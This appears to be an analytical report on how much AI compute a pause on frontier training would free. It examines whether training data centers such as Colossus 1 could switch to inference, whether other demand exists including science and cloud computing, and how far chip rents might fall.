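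The chip counts for GPT-4.5 offer a partial check. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so it must have been a little under 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. The 40,000 to 100,000 H100s that trained GPT-4.5 would have been 0.6 to 1.5 percent of that. Their share during the run was somewhat higher, because the stock was smaller earlier in the year, but the run used them for only three to five months.

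A ban on final runs alone would therefore free very little hardware. In 2025, chipmakers took a little over a week to add 2.6 percent to the world's stock, and less than three months to add 27 percent, the larger estimate for all research at the five developers. Still, 27 percent would be a great deal of hardware to release at once, and finding other customers for it could be much harder.

Restraining frontier training would also free chips unevenly, which the small average doesn't show. While GPT-4.5 was training, it probably took at least a tenth of OpenAI's compute, most likely in a single cluster in Arizona. A cluster like that could suddenly lose its main use, while most other data centers would be unaffected.

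A ban on final runs might free more than 2 or 3 percent, because much of the other research is preparation for them. The length of the ban may matter almost as much as what it covers. A company that could not train its next model for ten years would have little reason to keep testing ideas for it, but during a six-month pause it would probably use the time for experiments, to be ready when the pause ended.

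### Why the answer changes with the date

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share is rising. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Their computing power should grow even faster because each dollar buys more of it every year. Chipmakers' quarterly sales of new computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

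In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would have 40 percent after about two and a half years and roughly 80 percent after five. Epoch calls this naive, and growth like that would eventually run into the limits of chip production. But AI companies are trying to expand this quickly. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, and Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure.

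Some deals only move chips among the five developers. SpaceX, which owns xAI's data centers, agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month, according to Epoch AI. Such a deal could change which developer has the most compute without changing their combined total.

Leading developers can gain a larger share of the world's AI chips without using a larger share for research. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5 times in 2025, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the spending splits apply to those fleets, its research compute roughly tripled, from about 280,000 to 870,000. The world's stock also tripled, so OpenAI's research may have used about the same fraction of it at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, with nearly all of the company's gain in share going to serving customers.

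That pattern might not last, and the amount of compute a research ban would free depends heavily on whether it does. If the five developers came to use 80 percent of the world's compute and still devoted half of their share to research, a ban would free 40 percent of a much larger stock of chips. If research had fallen to a quarter of their share, a ban would free 20 percent, close to the lower estimate for the end of 2025.

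## Can a data center built for training serve users instead?

A data center built for training can usually serve users instead, with the same chips and little physical work. When Anthropic leased Colossus 1, which xAI had built to train its Grok models, it expected to have the site's full capacity within the month. But when a training site serves users, some of the equipment the owner paid for sits idle, mainly the network that lets tens of thousands of chips work as one. A site may also go unused if it is badly designed or comes onto the market when few people need more chips, as happened to many data centers in China.

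Training and inference need different things from each layer of a data center:

| Layer | Training needs | Inference needs | After a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fast arithmetic, with every chip at the same pace | Less arithmetic per byte of memory read | Some arithmetic speed goes unused |
| Memory | Space for the model and for the records used to adjust it | Fast reading, and space for each user's conversation | Chips with slow or small memory serve fewer users |
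| Network | Fast links across the whole cluster | Fast links within groups of chips | Links between the groups carry little |
| Location | Cheap land and electricity | Moderate distance from users, sometimes a particular country | Some customers are out of reach |
| Cooling | Removal of a great deal of heat | The same, or slightly less | Almost nothing changes |
| Power | A large supply that can handle sudden swings | A supply that rarely fails | The site may need more backup |

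### Chips and memory

The same chips can handle training and inference because both use mostly the same arithmetic. Training runs a model forward to make a prediction, then backward to work out how to adjust each parameter, while inference only runs it forward. The Chinese developer DeepSeek serves its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, at the same numerical precision it uses in training. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's own account of this.

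Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy much as training does. In the second, it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token the chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory again, and memory is slow compared with arithmetic. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but it can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes:

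**2,000 trillion ÷ 3.35 trillion ≈ 600 operations for each byte read**

Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter. If each parameter takes up one byte, a chip serving a single user would use around 0.3 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Companies avoid this by serving many users together, so the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to everyone's next token. With 300 users, the arithmetic would take about as long as reading the parameters. In practice, reading takes longer because the chip must also read stored data for each conversation, which users can't share. Long conversations therefore slow the chip down however many users it serves.

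After a data center switches from training to serving users, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 is no faster than the H100 at arithmetic, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it about 40 percent faster. Both chips count as one H100-equivalent, although the H200 could generate up to 40 percent more tokens a second. H100-equivalents are therefore a better guide to how much training a site could do than to how much it could earn from users.

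Training also needs much more memory for each copy of a model than inference does. A common method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself, its latest adjustment and a running record of earlier ones. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need nearly 11 trillion bytes, or all the memory of about 134 H100s. For inference at one byte per parameter, nine H100s could hold the same model, with a little room left for conversations. After a switch to inference, the site could use the extra memory to run many copies of the model.

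### The network between chips

Training needs a very fast network because the chips share their adjustments to the model after every round of calculation, and none can start the next round until the slowest has finished. During inference, separate copies of a model don't need to communicate with each other because they handle different users' requests.

A single copy can still need a fast network of its own. Much of DeepSeek-V3 consists of small specialized parts called experts, and each token goes through only eight of the 256 in a layer. Giving every expert 300 tokens to work on at once would take about 9,600 people using the model at the same moment:

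**300 × 256 ÷ 8 = 9,600**

One server doesn't have enough memory for that many conversations, so DeepSeek spreads the experts over many servers, which pass tokens back and forth at every layer. LMSYS, a group that develops free software for running models, rebuilt this system on 12 servers with eight H100s each, putting prefill and writing on separate servers. Its *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per server.

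A site with 100,000 H100s could run about 1,000 groups of that size. The links inside each group would stay busy, but the links between groups would be mostly idle, which is the clearest waste in a switch to inference. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, inspectors could slow the connections between chips to prevent training. Slowing only the links between groups would do the owner little harm, but slowing the links inside them would make the service worse and more expensive.

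### Distance from users

Owners can put training sites wherever land and electricity are cheap, which may be a long way from most users. The distance adds little delay, because light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber:

**round-trip delay ≈ 2 × distance ÷ 200 kilometers per millisecond**

San Francisco is about 2,900 kilometers from Memphis, so a message and its reply would take at least 29 milliseconds. London is about 7,000 kilometers from Memphis, which raises the minimum to 70 milliseconds. Real cables take detours, which might add 50 percent to these times. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs ten seconds for a 500-token answer, so someone in London would wait about 1 percent longer for the full answer. Most of that delay would come at the start, because the answer appears as the model writes it.

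A delay of a tenth of a second matters more in spoken conversation, where people usually reply within about a fifth of a second, and in controlling robots or suggesting code while a programmer types. An AI agent that consults a distant computer hundreds of times would face the delay each time, although that might add less than a minute to an hour's work. A remote site could leave delay-sensitive jobs to closer ones and still handle most chatbot and coding work.

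The law can bar a data center from serving some users even if it is fast enough. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* explains that customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need computing in their own region to meet rules about where data may go. A data center in Memphis can't serve a European hospital that has to keep its records in Europe. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe, partly for customers like these.

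### Cooling and power

Cooling needs the least change. A chip turns nearly all of its electricity into heat whatever it is computing, so a system that can cool chips during training can also cool them while they serve users.

Switching a data center from training to inference would change its pattern of power demand. In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so a large site's demand can jump by tens of megawatts in a moment. Owners install batteries and other equipment to smooth these swings. They would need less of this equipment for inference, where demand rises and falls over the day with the number of users.

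Serving customers requires a power supply that seldom fails. A training run that loses power can restart from its last saved copy, so some owners spend less on backup generators, but customers in the middle of a task are less tolerant of outages. An owner could add generators as part of the cost of conversion, or arrange for another site to take over during an outage.

### Chips that only do inference

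Data centers may become harder to convert as companies buy chips that can't train large models. The first chip from the American company Groq keeps parameters in about 230 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory. Holding DeepSeek-V3 for inference would take nearly 3,000 of these chips, and holding everything needed to train it would take more than 45,000. In 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip meant only for prefill.

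A ban on training would not directly affect a data center full of specialized inference chips. Owners of training chips might fare worse, because they would have to compete for users with hardware that serves them more cheaply. Loss estimates based on today's chips, which do both jobs fairly well, could therefore understate the losses from a ban that began in 2030. A country with more specialized inference chips would also have less hardware to return to training, which might strengthen the restraint.

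Software can also tie a site to certain customers, because moving models from one kind of chip to another takes a lot of engineering. A large developer can do it. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. But far more customers have software for Nvidia's chips than for Amazon's or Google's, so an owner of Nvidia chips would probably find it easier to replace a tenant.

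### DeepSeek's daily switch

In 2025, DeepSeek was moving machines between inference and research every day. Demand for its models was high during the day and low at night, so it used all the machines to serve users at peak hours and moved some to research and training overnight.

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) repeats figures that DeepSeek published for the 24 hours ending at noon on February 28, 2025. DeepSeek ran V3 and R1 on an average of 226.75 servers, with a peak of 278. Each server had eight H800s, so that is about 1,810 chips on average and 2,220 at the peak. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so at busy times it needed slightly more chips to serve both models than it had used to train one of them.

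This is good evidence that switching can be routine. DeepSeek did not change its hardware or numerical precision, and it could move machines from training to serving users and back within a day. But it was running its own software on its own chips, and its fleet of about 2,000 chips was small compared with a frontier data center. A new tenant would also have to install its models and be satisfied that they were secure in someone else's building.

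Banning training would also make it harder to keep chips busy at night, as DeepSeek's schedule shows. DeepSeek ran research at night because that work could wait until users had gone to bed. Averaged over the day, about 18 percent of the servers it needed at its peak were free for other work. Without permitted research to fill those hours, an owner would need customers in other time zones or jobs that can wait, such as scientific calculations.

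### Why Colossus 1 changed hands

Colossus 1 in Memphis is the largest known case of a site moving from training one company's models to serving another's. In 2024, xAI converted an old factory and had the first chips running in 122 days. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would take over all of the site's computing capacity, by then more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts.

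Anthropic said the new capacity would directly help its Pro and Max subscribers, and the same day it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* reports that Anthropic had been aggressively capping customers' use because it could not keep up with demand.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he was willing to lease the site to Anthropic because his company "had already moved training to Colossus 2," according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. In its prospectus, SpaceX presented the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity.

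A month later, people familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a less flattering account, reported in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026). They said SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models at Colossus 1 and two other sites at once. The other sites were more than ten miles from Colossus 1, and delays on the links between them, made worse by aging network equipment, slowed the work. The chips also differed, with several generations at Colossus 1 and mostly Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the newer sites. SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Both accounts could be true, since trouble with the old site would have been a good reason to move training to a new one.

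Ten miles of fiber adds about 0.16 milliseconds to a round trip. Users couldn't notice that delay, so it doesn't matter for inference. It can be a serious problem for training, though, because the chips exchange messages constantly and the delay is many times longer than a message takes inside a cluster.

The effect of mixed chips can be exaggerated. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*, from Tom's Hardware, relies on a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which estimated that the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. xAI had reportedly achieved only 11 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google. Tom's Hardware blames xAI's low figure on fast chips waiting for slow ones.

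The arithmetic doesn't support the mismatch in chip speeds as the main cause. If a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site's full speed would equal 250,000 H100s. Holding every chip to an H100's pace would reduce that to 220,000, a loss of 12 percent, which is far too small to explain a drop from 40 percent to 11 percent. The mismatch would have hurt much more when SpaceX tried to join Colossus 1 to its newer sites, because each Blackwell chip at those sites could have lost around 60 percent of its speed. Engineers can reduce this loss by giving slower chips less work, though that makes the software more complicated.

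A mix of chip types does little harm to inference. Anthropic can run separate copies of Claude on each kind of chip, so a copy on H100s doesn't slow down one on GB200s.

These problems make the lease strong evidence that the hardware can move to inference, but weaker evidence about how much a developer would lose under a ban. SpaceX gave up a site that it was already struggling to use for frontier training, and it had a better one available. A developer forced to stop training at its newest site would give up something much more valuable.

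### What Anthropic pays

SpaceX disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. After the first three months, either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. By then the deal also covered part of Colossus 2. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that Anthropic was getting about 325,000 chips in all.

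That works out to about $5.30 per chip-hour, but this rate is not a good estimate for Colossus 1. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic was adding GB200s at Colossus 2, which should rent for more than the older chips that fill most of Colossus 1. Google's lease of SpaceX chips comes to roughly $11.50 per chip-hour.

Before SpaceX published its terms, Mirae estimated from typical rental prices that Colossus 1 alone might earn $5–6 billion a year, or about $2.60 to $3.10 per chip-hour. If the $15 billion annual payment were divided equally among the 325,000 chips, Colossus 1's share would be about $10 billion. The true figure is probably between the two estimates. Either would be a large income for a site whose owner had moved its training elsewhere.

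The contract has since grown. In October, Anthropic reported commitments of up to $120.5 billion into 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of the companies' filings, *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). The monthly price should reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give notice on the first agreement until January 2027, or on the second until March.

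Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, because of computing leases, Grok and the purchase of the coding company Cursor. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for about $5 billion of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter.

Anthropic was partly paying for speed. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company counted $5 billion of short-term compute for the quarter, the more expensive kind it buys when demand exceeds its long-term supply. That is almost exactly what the unnamed customer paid SpaceX. Anthropic has separate agreements with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom for up to ten gigawatts, but much of that won't arrive until 2027 or later, so it had little choice but to pay extra for chips that were already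 running.

### Would the next site find a tenant?

Citing a shortage of chips, SpaceX told American regulators that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers." SpaceX had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to file the contracts. Google's lease supports the claim for 2026, and Meta was reportedly in talks that summer to rent some of its computing power to Anthropic.

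If a pause forced Anthropic to stop its research, it could move its research chips to serving subscribers and would have much less need to rent SpaceX's. Anthropic's research compute at the end of 2025 was probably about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the size of Colossus 1, if it divided its chips roughly evenly between research and inference. The 90-day clause would let it end the rental quickly once the fixed periods had ended.

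All five leading American developers would be in the same position. Their research probably used 3 to 4.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A ban on all of it would free as much computing capacity as 12 to 17 sites the size of Colossus 1. The lease tested demand for only one such site, and it did so during a shortage.

The owner could also end the lease. Musk has said that SpaceX might need the chips back if compute becomes "super tight." A ban on frontier training would give him less reason to reclaim them for Grok, so the site would be more dependable for renters. Customers might pay a little more for that, but they would have many other options.

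A lease to an outside company does not prove that the chips have moved to inference. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the start-up Reflection AI, another SpaceX tenant, was renting capacity while it was still training its models. Depending on the limit, a cap could rule out some of that work. The name of the site does not show how its chips are used either. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while Anthropic was adding chips there, according to a passage from the prospectus that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes.

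### China's idle data centers

China's experience is the best reason not to assume that training sites will find another use. In March 2025, Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review that many of the country's new AI data centers were sitting empty. Her sources included contractors, project managers and an executive at an AI server vendor. Her investigation, summarized in AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), also cited Chinese news reports that as much as 80 percent of the newly built computing capacity was unused. Chen did not measure that figure herself.

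Companies and local governments in China proposed more than 500 data center projects in 2023, and at least 150 were operating by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*. Several things went wrong at once, and only some of them would be relevant to a pause.

Many sites were bad data centers. Few of the engineers had built one before, and executives relied on middlemen who inflated their forecasts. The sites were expensive to run and poorly suited to current AI work. Some investors never planned to sell computing. They wanted cheap land, loans or subsidized electricity, which they could sell back to the grid at a profit. These cases are weak evidence about a site that Google or Anthropic has already used to train a frontier model.

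Location was also a problem, because developers had built large sites in rural and inland areas, where costs were low, expecting customers to use them for training. These sites became less attractive when demand moved toward inference. Network delay probably does not fully explain this for ordinary chatbots, since a distance of 2,000 kilometers adds only about 20 milliseconds to a round trip at the speed of light in fiber. Poor connections or a shortage of staff with the skills to keep a customer-facing service running may have mattered more.

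Weak demand for training is the part of this episode that most resembles a pause. After DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, many Chinese companies reconsidered how much hardware they needed. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or from about $4.10 to $1.70 per chip-hour. Rents fell by nearly 60 percent even though H100s can run inference. Some of that fall must have come from the number of new chips, and the reports don't separate the two causes.

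Some owners gave local companies vouchers for free computing and still could not fill their sites. Others shut their sites down because the rent would not have covered electricity and maintenance. Dixit and Pindyck's theory predicts that a finished plant will keep running even at very low prices, but rents at the sites that closed were too low even for that. Unlike a frontier data center, though, many of these sites had probably never been valuable in their first use.

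People in the Chinese industry expected the government to take over the failing sites and give them to more capable operators. Alibaba had announced more than $50 billion of spending on cloud and AI infrastructure, and ByteDance another $20 billion, so at least these two companies might have wanted the better sites. It is unclear how many sites have since changed hands, found customers or closed for good.

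## Is there enough other demand, and at what price?

Other demand could probably keep most repurposed AI chips running, but only at lower rents. Nearly all of that demand would have to come from inference, because public science has too little money to rent many of the chips and ordinary cloud computing mostly needs a different kind of processor. If a ban on research freed a fifth of the world's AI compute, rents might fall by 11 to 36 percent at first. After that, rents would depend mainly on whether people kept finding new uses for AI without new models.

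### Chip rents in 2026

AI chips were scarce for most of 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30 percent that year. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic rationed its subscribers' usage before it rented Colossus 1. Work done between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time used up more of a customer's allowance, because Europeans and Americans are both at work during those hours.

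Rents were higher still by the autumn. Renting a B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at short notice cost 28 percent more in November than in May, according to data from the price tracker Silicon Data reported in TMTPost's *Nvidia B200 spot rental prices up 28 percent in six months*. Prices for one-year contracts had risen 22 percent and for two-year contracts only 14 percent, which suggests that renters expected the shortage to ease.

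It may have begun to ease in November. TMTPost's *SpaceX reportedly cuts Blackwell rents by up to 35 percent* describes a report by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that SpaceX had cut the rent on small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its biggest customers were already paying. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, which SpaceX was offering from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the going rate. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, adds that an index of actual rental deals for the B300, Nvidia's newest Blackwell chip, had fallen 24 percent since mid-October.

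The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* calls this a "sudden overhang of supply." Interviews with brokers in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* suggest that some AI start-ups may have rented too much computing capacity. Still, $5 an hour for an H200 is well above the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI assumed for an H100 when it estimated the cost of GPT-4.5.

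Contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent in November, which SemiAnalysis attributes to new supply rather than weaker demand. Wallstreetcn's *Nvidia's top GPU prices fall month on month for the first time* (2026) summarizes its reasoning. For most of the year, nearly all new chips went into five-year contracts, so hardly any were available for shorter periods. Then several sources of supply appeared together. Nvidia's partners were preparing more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX was building three gigawatts, some of it for short-term rental. A new American export rule also left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to foreign customers, without tenants.

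The export rule had an effect similar to a pause, on a smaller scale, because it took away a use of finished data centers without changing the hardware. But 300 megawatts is only about the size of Colossus 1, and a ban on all research at the five leading American developers would free at least ten times that site's computing capacity. Because so few chips are on the short-term market, releasing that much capacity could lower short-term rents much more than the average rent across all contracts.

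Elon Musk said on November 28 that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper to rent while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has chips to rent out, so he has good reason to deny that there is a glut, but the pattern is plausible because large training runs need tight connections and most inference doesn't. A ban on training would remove the main reason to pay extra for those connections, and the big clusters would have to compete with small ones for the same inference customers.

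Training also causes some of the current shortage of inference capacity. Wallstreetcn reports that Musk was looking for GB300s to rent so that SpaceX could run Grok elsewhere and use the unleased part of Colossus 2 entirely for training. Like Anthropic, SpaceX would have less need to rent if a pause stopped its training, so fewer customers would be waiting for the chips than today's shortage suggests.

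### Would inference keep growing without new models?

The amount of inference needed to fill the chips is easier to picture in tokens. The five developers' research used at least 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In LMSYS's test of DeepSeek-V3, a server with eight H100s wrote 22,300 tokens a second. If half of the servers read prompts and the other half wrote answers, the research chips could produce:

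**3 million ÷ 8 × ½ × 22,300 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 360 trillion tokens a day**

Divided among a billion people, that output would be 360,000 tokens each per day, or about three novels, which is more than anyone would read. But an AI agent writing 50 tokens a second would produce that many in two hours. Frontier models are probably bigger and slower than DeepSeek-V3, so the real output would be lower. Chatbot conversations could not use all of the chips' capacity, but office workers who left agents running for part of the day could.

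The optimistic view is that existing models have years of unused applications, because companies take a long time to reorganize their work around a new technology. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) makes this point about electricity. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, and about half by 1920. Factories gained most once they had changed their buildings and the order of work to suit the motors. Similarly, a hospital or an insurer could spend years connecting today's models to its records and checking where they can be trusted. Better software around the models would help, and a cap would probably allow some fine-tuning (a little further training for a particular job).

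A cap on training might even increase demand for inference. Models often give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, or try it several times and choose the best attempt. Developers who could not train a better model would have more reason to use chips this way, and they wouldn't need anyone's permission to do it, though each extra hour would improve the answers less.

Running freely downloadable ("open") models could also use a lot of the hardware. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared 11 of them with eight closed models, which only their developers can run. The cheapest adequate open model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Running an open model on rented chips cost $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output, provided the chips were always busy. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, argues that this demand can keep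 older chips useful after newer ones arrive.

On the pessimistic view, demand grows because each new model can do things the last one couldn't. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, while demand was growing fastest for coding and agents. By then, businesses had been able to buy chatbots for three years. If they were waiting for models that could finish long tasks, other businesses may be waiting for models that don't exist yet. If so, under a restraint on frontier training, growth would slow sharply once customers had adopted today's models for the jobs they do well, perhaps within a year or two.

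During a pause, customers would have no better model to switch to. People who hold this view sometimes point out that customers abandon an old model as soon as a better one appears, but this is weak evidence about a pause because it shows which model customers prefer when they have a choice.

Recent prices don't settle the question. Parekh notes that B200 rents rose 48 percent from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent, and he reads this as evidence that people use much more AI when it gets cheaper. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so customers may have been responding to better models as much as to lower prices.

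A pause would eliminate some of today's inference whichever view is right. A research ban would end much of the inference AI companies use for their own experiments. Investors also pay for some of the compute that customers appear to be buying. Anthropic's backers tolerate its operating losses partly because they expect to profit from future models.

The optimistic view looks more likely to be right for the first year or two, because many customers have only just begun to use agents, which consume many tokens. After that it is a guess, because models have improved every year since ChatGPT appeared and nobody has seen how demand would change if they stopped improving.

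### Scientific computing

Many of the newest AI chips are bad at the double-precision arithmetic that traditional scientific programs need, although supporters of a pause often suggest giving the chips to science. Double precision stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. AI models work well with 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number, because a small error in one of billions of parameters hardly changes the answer.

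Small errors matter much more in a simulation of an aircraft wing or an exploding star. The program calculates the state of the system at one moment, uses that to calculate the next, and may repeat this millions of times, so errors can build up. It may also have to subtract one large number from another that is almost equal. If the two numbers agree in their first six digits, subtracting them leaves ten useful digits in a 16-digit calculation and one in a seven-digit calculation.

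Nvidia has cut double precision to make room for AI arithmetic. An H100 can do up to 67 trillion double-precision operations a second and a B200 about 40 trillion. The B300 can do only about 1.3 trillion, although it is more than twice as fast as the H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. Google's and Amazon's AI chips have no double-precision hardware. A data center full of H100s would therefore run scientific programs that need double precision very well, while a newer and more expensive one might be nearly useless for them.

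Software can make up part of the difference. The best-known method, the Ozaki scheme, splits each double-precision number into slices of about eight bits, multiplies the slices on the chip's fast 8-bit units, and adds up the results. With seven slices per number, and leaving out products too small to matter, one multiplication becomes 28:

**H100: 2,000 trillion ÷ 28 ≈ 71 trillion operations a second**

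**B200: 4,500 trillion ÷ 28 ≈ 160 trillion operations a second**

These are upper limits, since splitting and adding also take time. On an H100, the method is barely faster than the chip's double-precision units, but on a B200 it could be up to four times as fast. It is less useful on a B300, where Nvidia also removed most of the 8-bit integer speed the usual version relies on. Researchers have adapted the method to other 8-bit formats, but those versions need more slices.

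Emulation works well only for multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes up much of the computing time in some chemistry and materials research. Weather and fluid simulations mostly do only a few operations on each number they read from memory. A B300 can read about 1 trillion double-precision numbers a second, but in that time it can do only 1.3 operations on each, compared with about 80 on an H100. Arithmetic speed would therefore limit most of these simulations on a B300.

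Some scientific programs don't need 16-digit precision. The European weather center ECMWF moved its main forecasts to single precision, about seven digits, in 2021. Programs that simulate how proteins move often mix precisions. AI models that forecast weather or predict the shapes of proteins suit the new chips well, and a cap that exempted scientific models would let researchers train these models as well as run them.

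Lack of money is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The US Department of Energy's office for advanced computing research, which pays for some of the world's fastest supercomputers, had a budget of about $1 billion in 2024. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure every nine days in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour per chip, the office's entire budget would rent about 57,000 H100s for a year, less than 2 percent of the 3 million that a research ban would free. The office could afford all 3 million only if each rented for less than 4 cents an hour.

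No owner could accept that. Alderson estimates that electricity for Colossus 1 would cost around $160 million a year at Tennessee's industrial prices, or about 8 cents per chip-hour. Governments could spend far more on science, and lower rents would help them. Without new money, though, researchers would use a small fraction of the chips, and the main benefit would be their discoveries rather than their rent.

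### Ordinary cloud computing

Most cloud computing runs on central processing units (CPUs), the kind of chip that runs a laptop. A CPU has a few dozen powerful cores that can each follow their own complicated instructions. An AI chip has thousands of simple units that do the same operation on many numbers at once. Websites, databases and payroll systems constantly branch to different instructions depending on the data, so an AI chip would run them slowly or not at all.

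AI servers contain CPUs to manage the other chips. A standard server with eight H100s has two CPUs, so a site with 100,000 H100s would have about 25,000. An owner could rent those out, but they would earn little compared with the AI chips.

AI chips suit a few large computing jobs besides frontier AI. The most important are probably the recommender systems at Meta and Google, which could use extra chips to choose advertisements more precisely. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such use for spare hardware. AI chips are less suited to rendering films than it might seem, because the H100 and its successors lack the special circuits that graphics cards use to trace rays of light.

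The building and its power supply could serve ordinary cloud customers if the owner replaced the servers. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for a 200-megawatt campus, reusing them would preserve at most $2.6 billion of the $8.2 billion cost, plus whatever the old chips sold for. The grid connection might be the most valuable part.

The rest of the site would suit ordinary cloud work less well. A campus designed for 100-kilowatt cabinets has room for about 2,000 of them. The same number of ordinary 10-kilowatt cabinets would use only a tenth of the power, and using the rest would require a much bigger building. Ordinary servers are also usually cooled by air, so much of the liquid cooling would go unused. Cloud companies like to build several data centers within a few dozen miles of one another so that each can quickly take over if another fails, which makes a single large campus far from the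 others less attractive. Converting to ordinary cloud work makes sense mainly for a site whose AI chips are worn out or were never installed.

### How far would rents fall?

How far rents fall depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers increase their use when the price falls by 1 percent. A 10 percent price cut would raise use by about 20 percent if the elasticity were 2, but by only about 5 percent if it were 0.5.

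Suppose a ban frees 20 of every 100 chips, close to the low estimate for all research at the five developers. The other uses had 80 chips and now have 100, an increase of 25 percent. Rents have to fall until customers want all 100. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the new rent is:

**new rent ÷ old rent = (1 − share freed)^(1 ÷ elasticity)**

The new rent is 80 percent of the old one if the elasticity is 1, 89 percent (the square root of 0.8) if it is 2, and 64 percent (0.8 squared) if it is 0.5. The table applies the formula to other amounts.

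| Share of compute freed | Extra supply for other uses | Fall in rents, elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (final training runs only) | 3% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 20% (low estimate for all research) | 25% | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| 27% (higher estimate for all research) | 37% | 15% | 27% | 47% |
| 40% (if developers' share of compute doubles) | 67% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

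A cap on final training runs would barely affect rents if other research continued. A ban on all research would lower the rent on every chip that came up for a new contract, including chips never used for training. Even the largest fall in the table would leave rents far above 8 cents an hour, so owners would keep nearly all the chips running.

Estimates of the elasticity are scarce. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025) found short-run elasticities just above 1 for language model tokens. The elasticity for chips is probably lower. If chip rent makes up half the price of a token, a 10 percent fall in rent lowers that price by only 5 percent, and customers use about 5 percent more tokens. The elasticity for chips would then be around 0.5, which makes the larger falls in the table more likely. It should be higher over several years, because companies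 would have time to build products that were unprofitable at the old prices.

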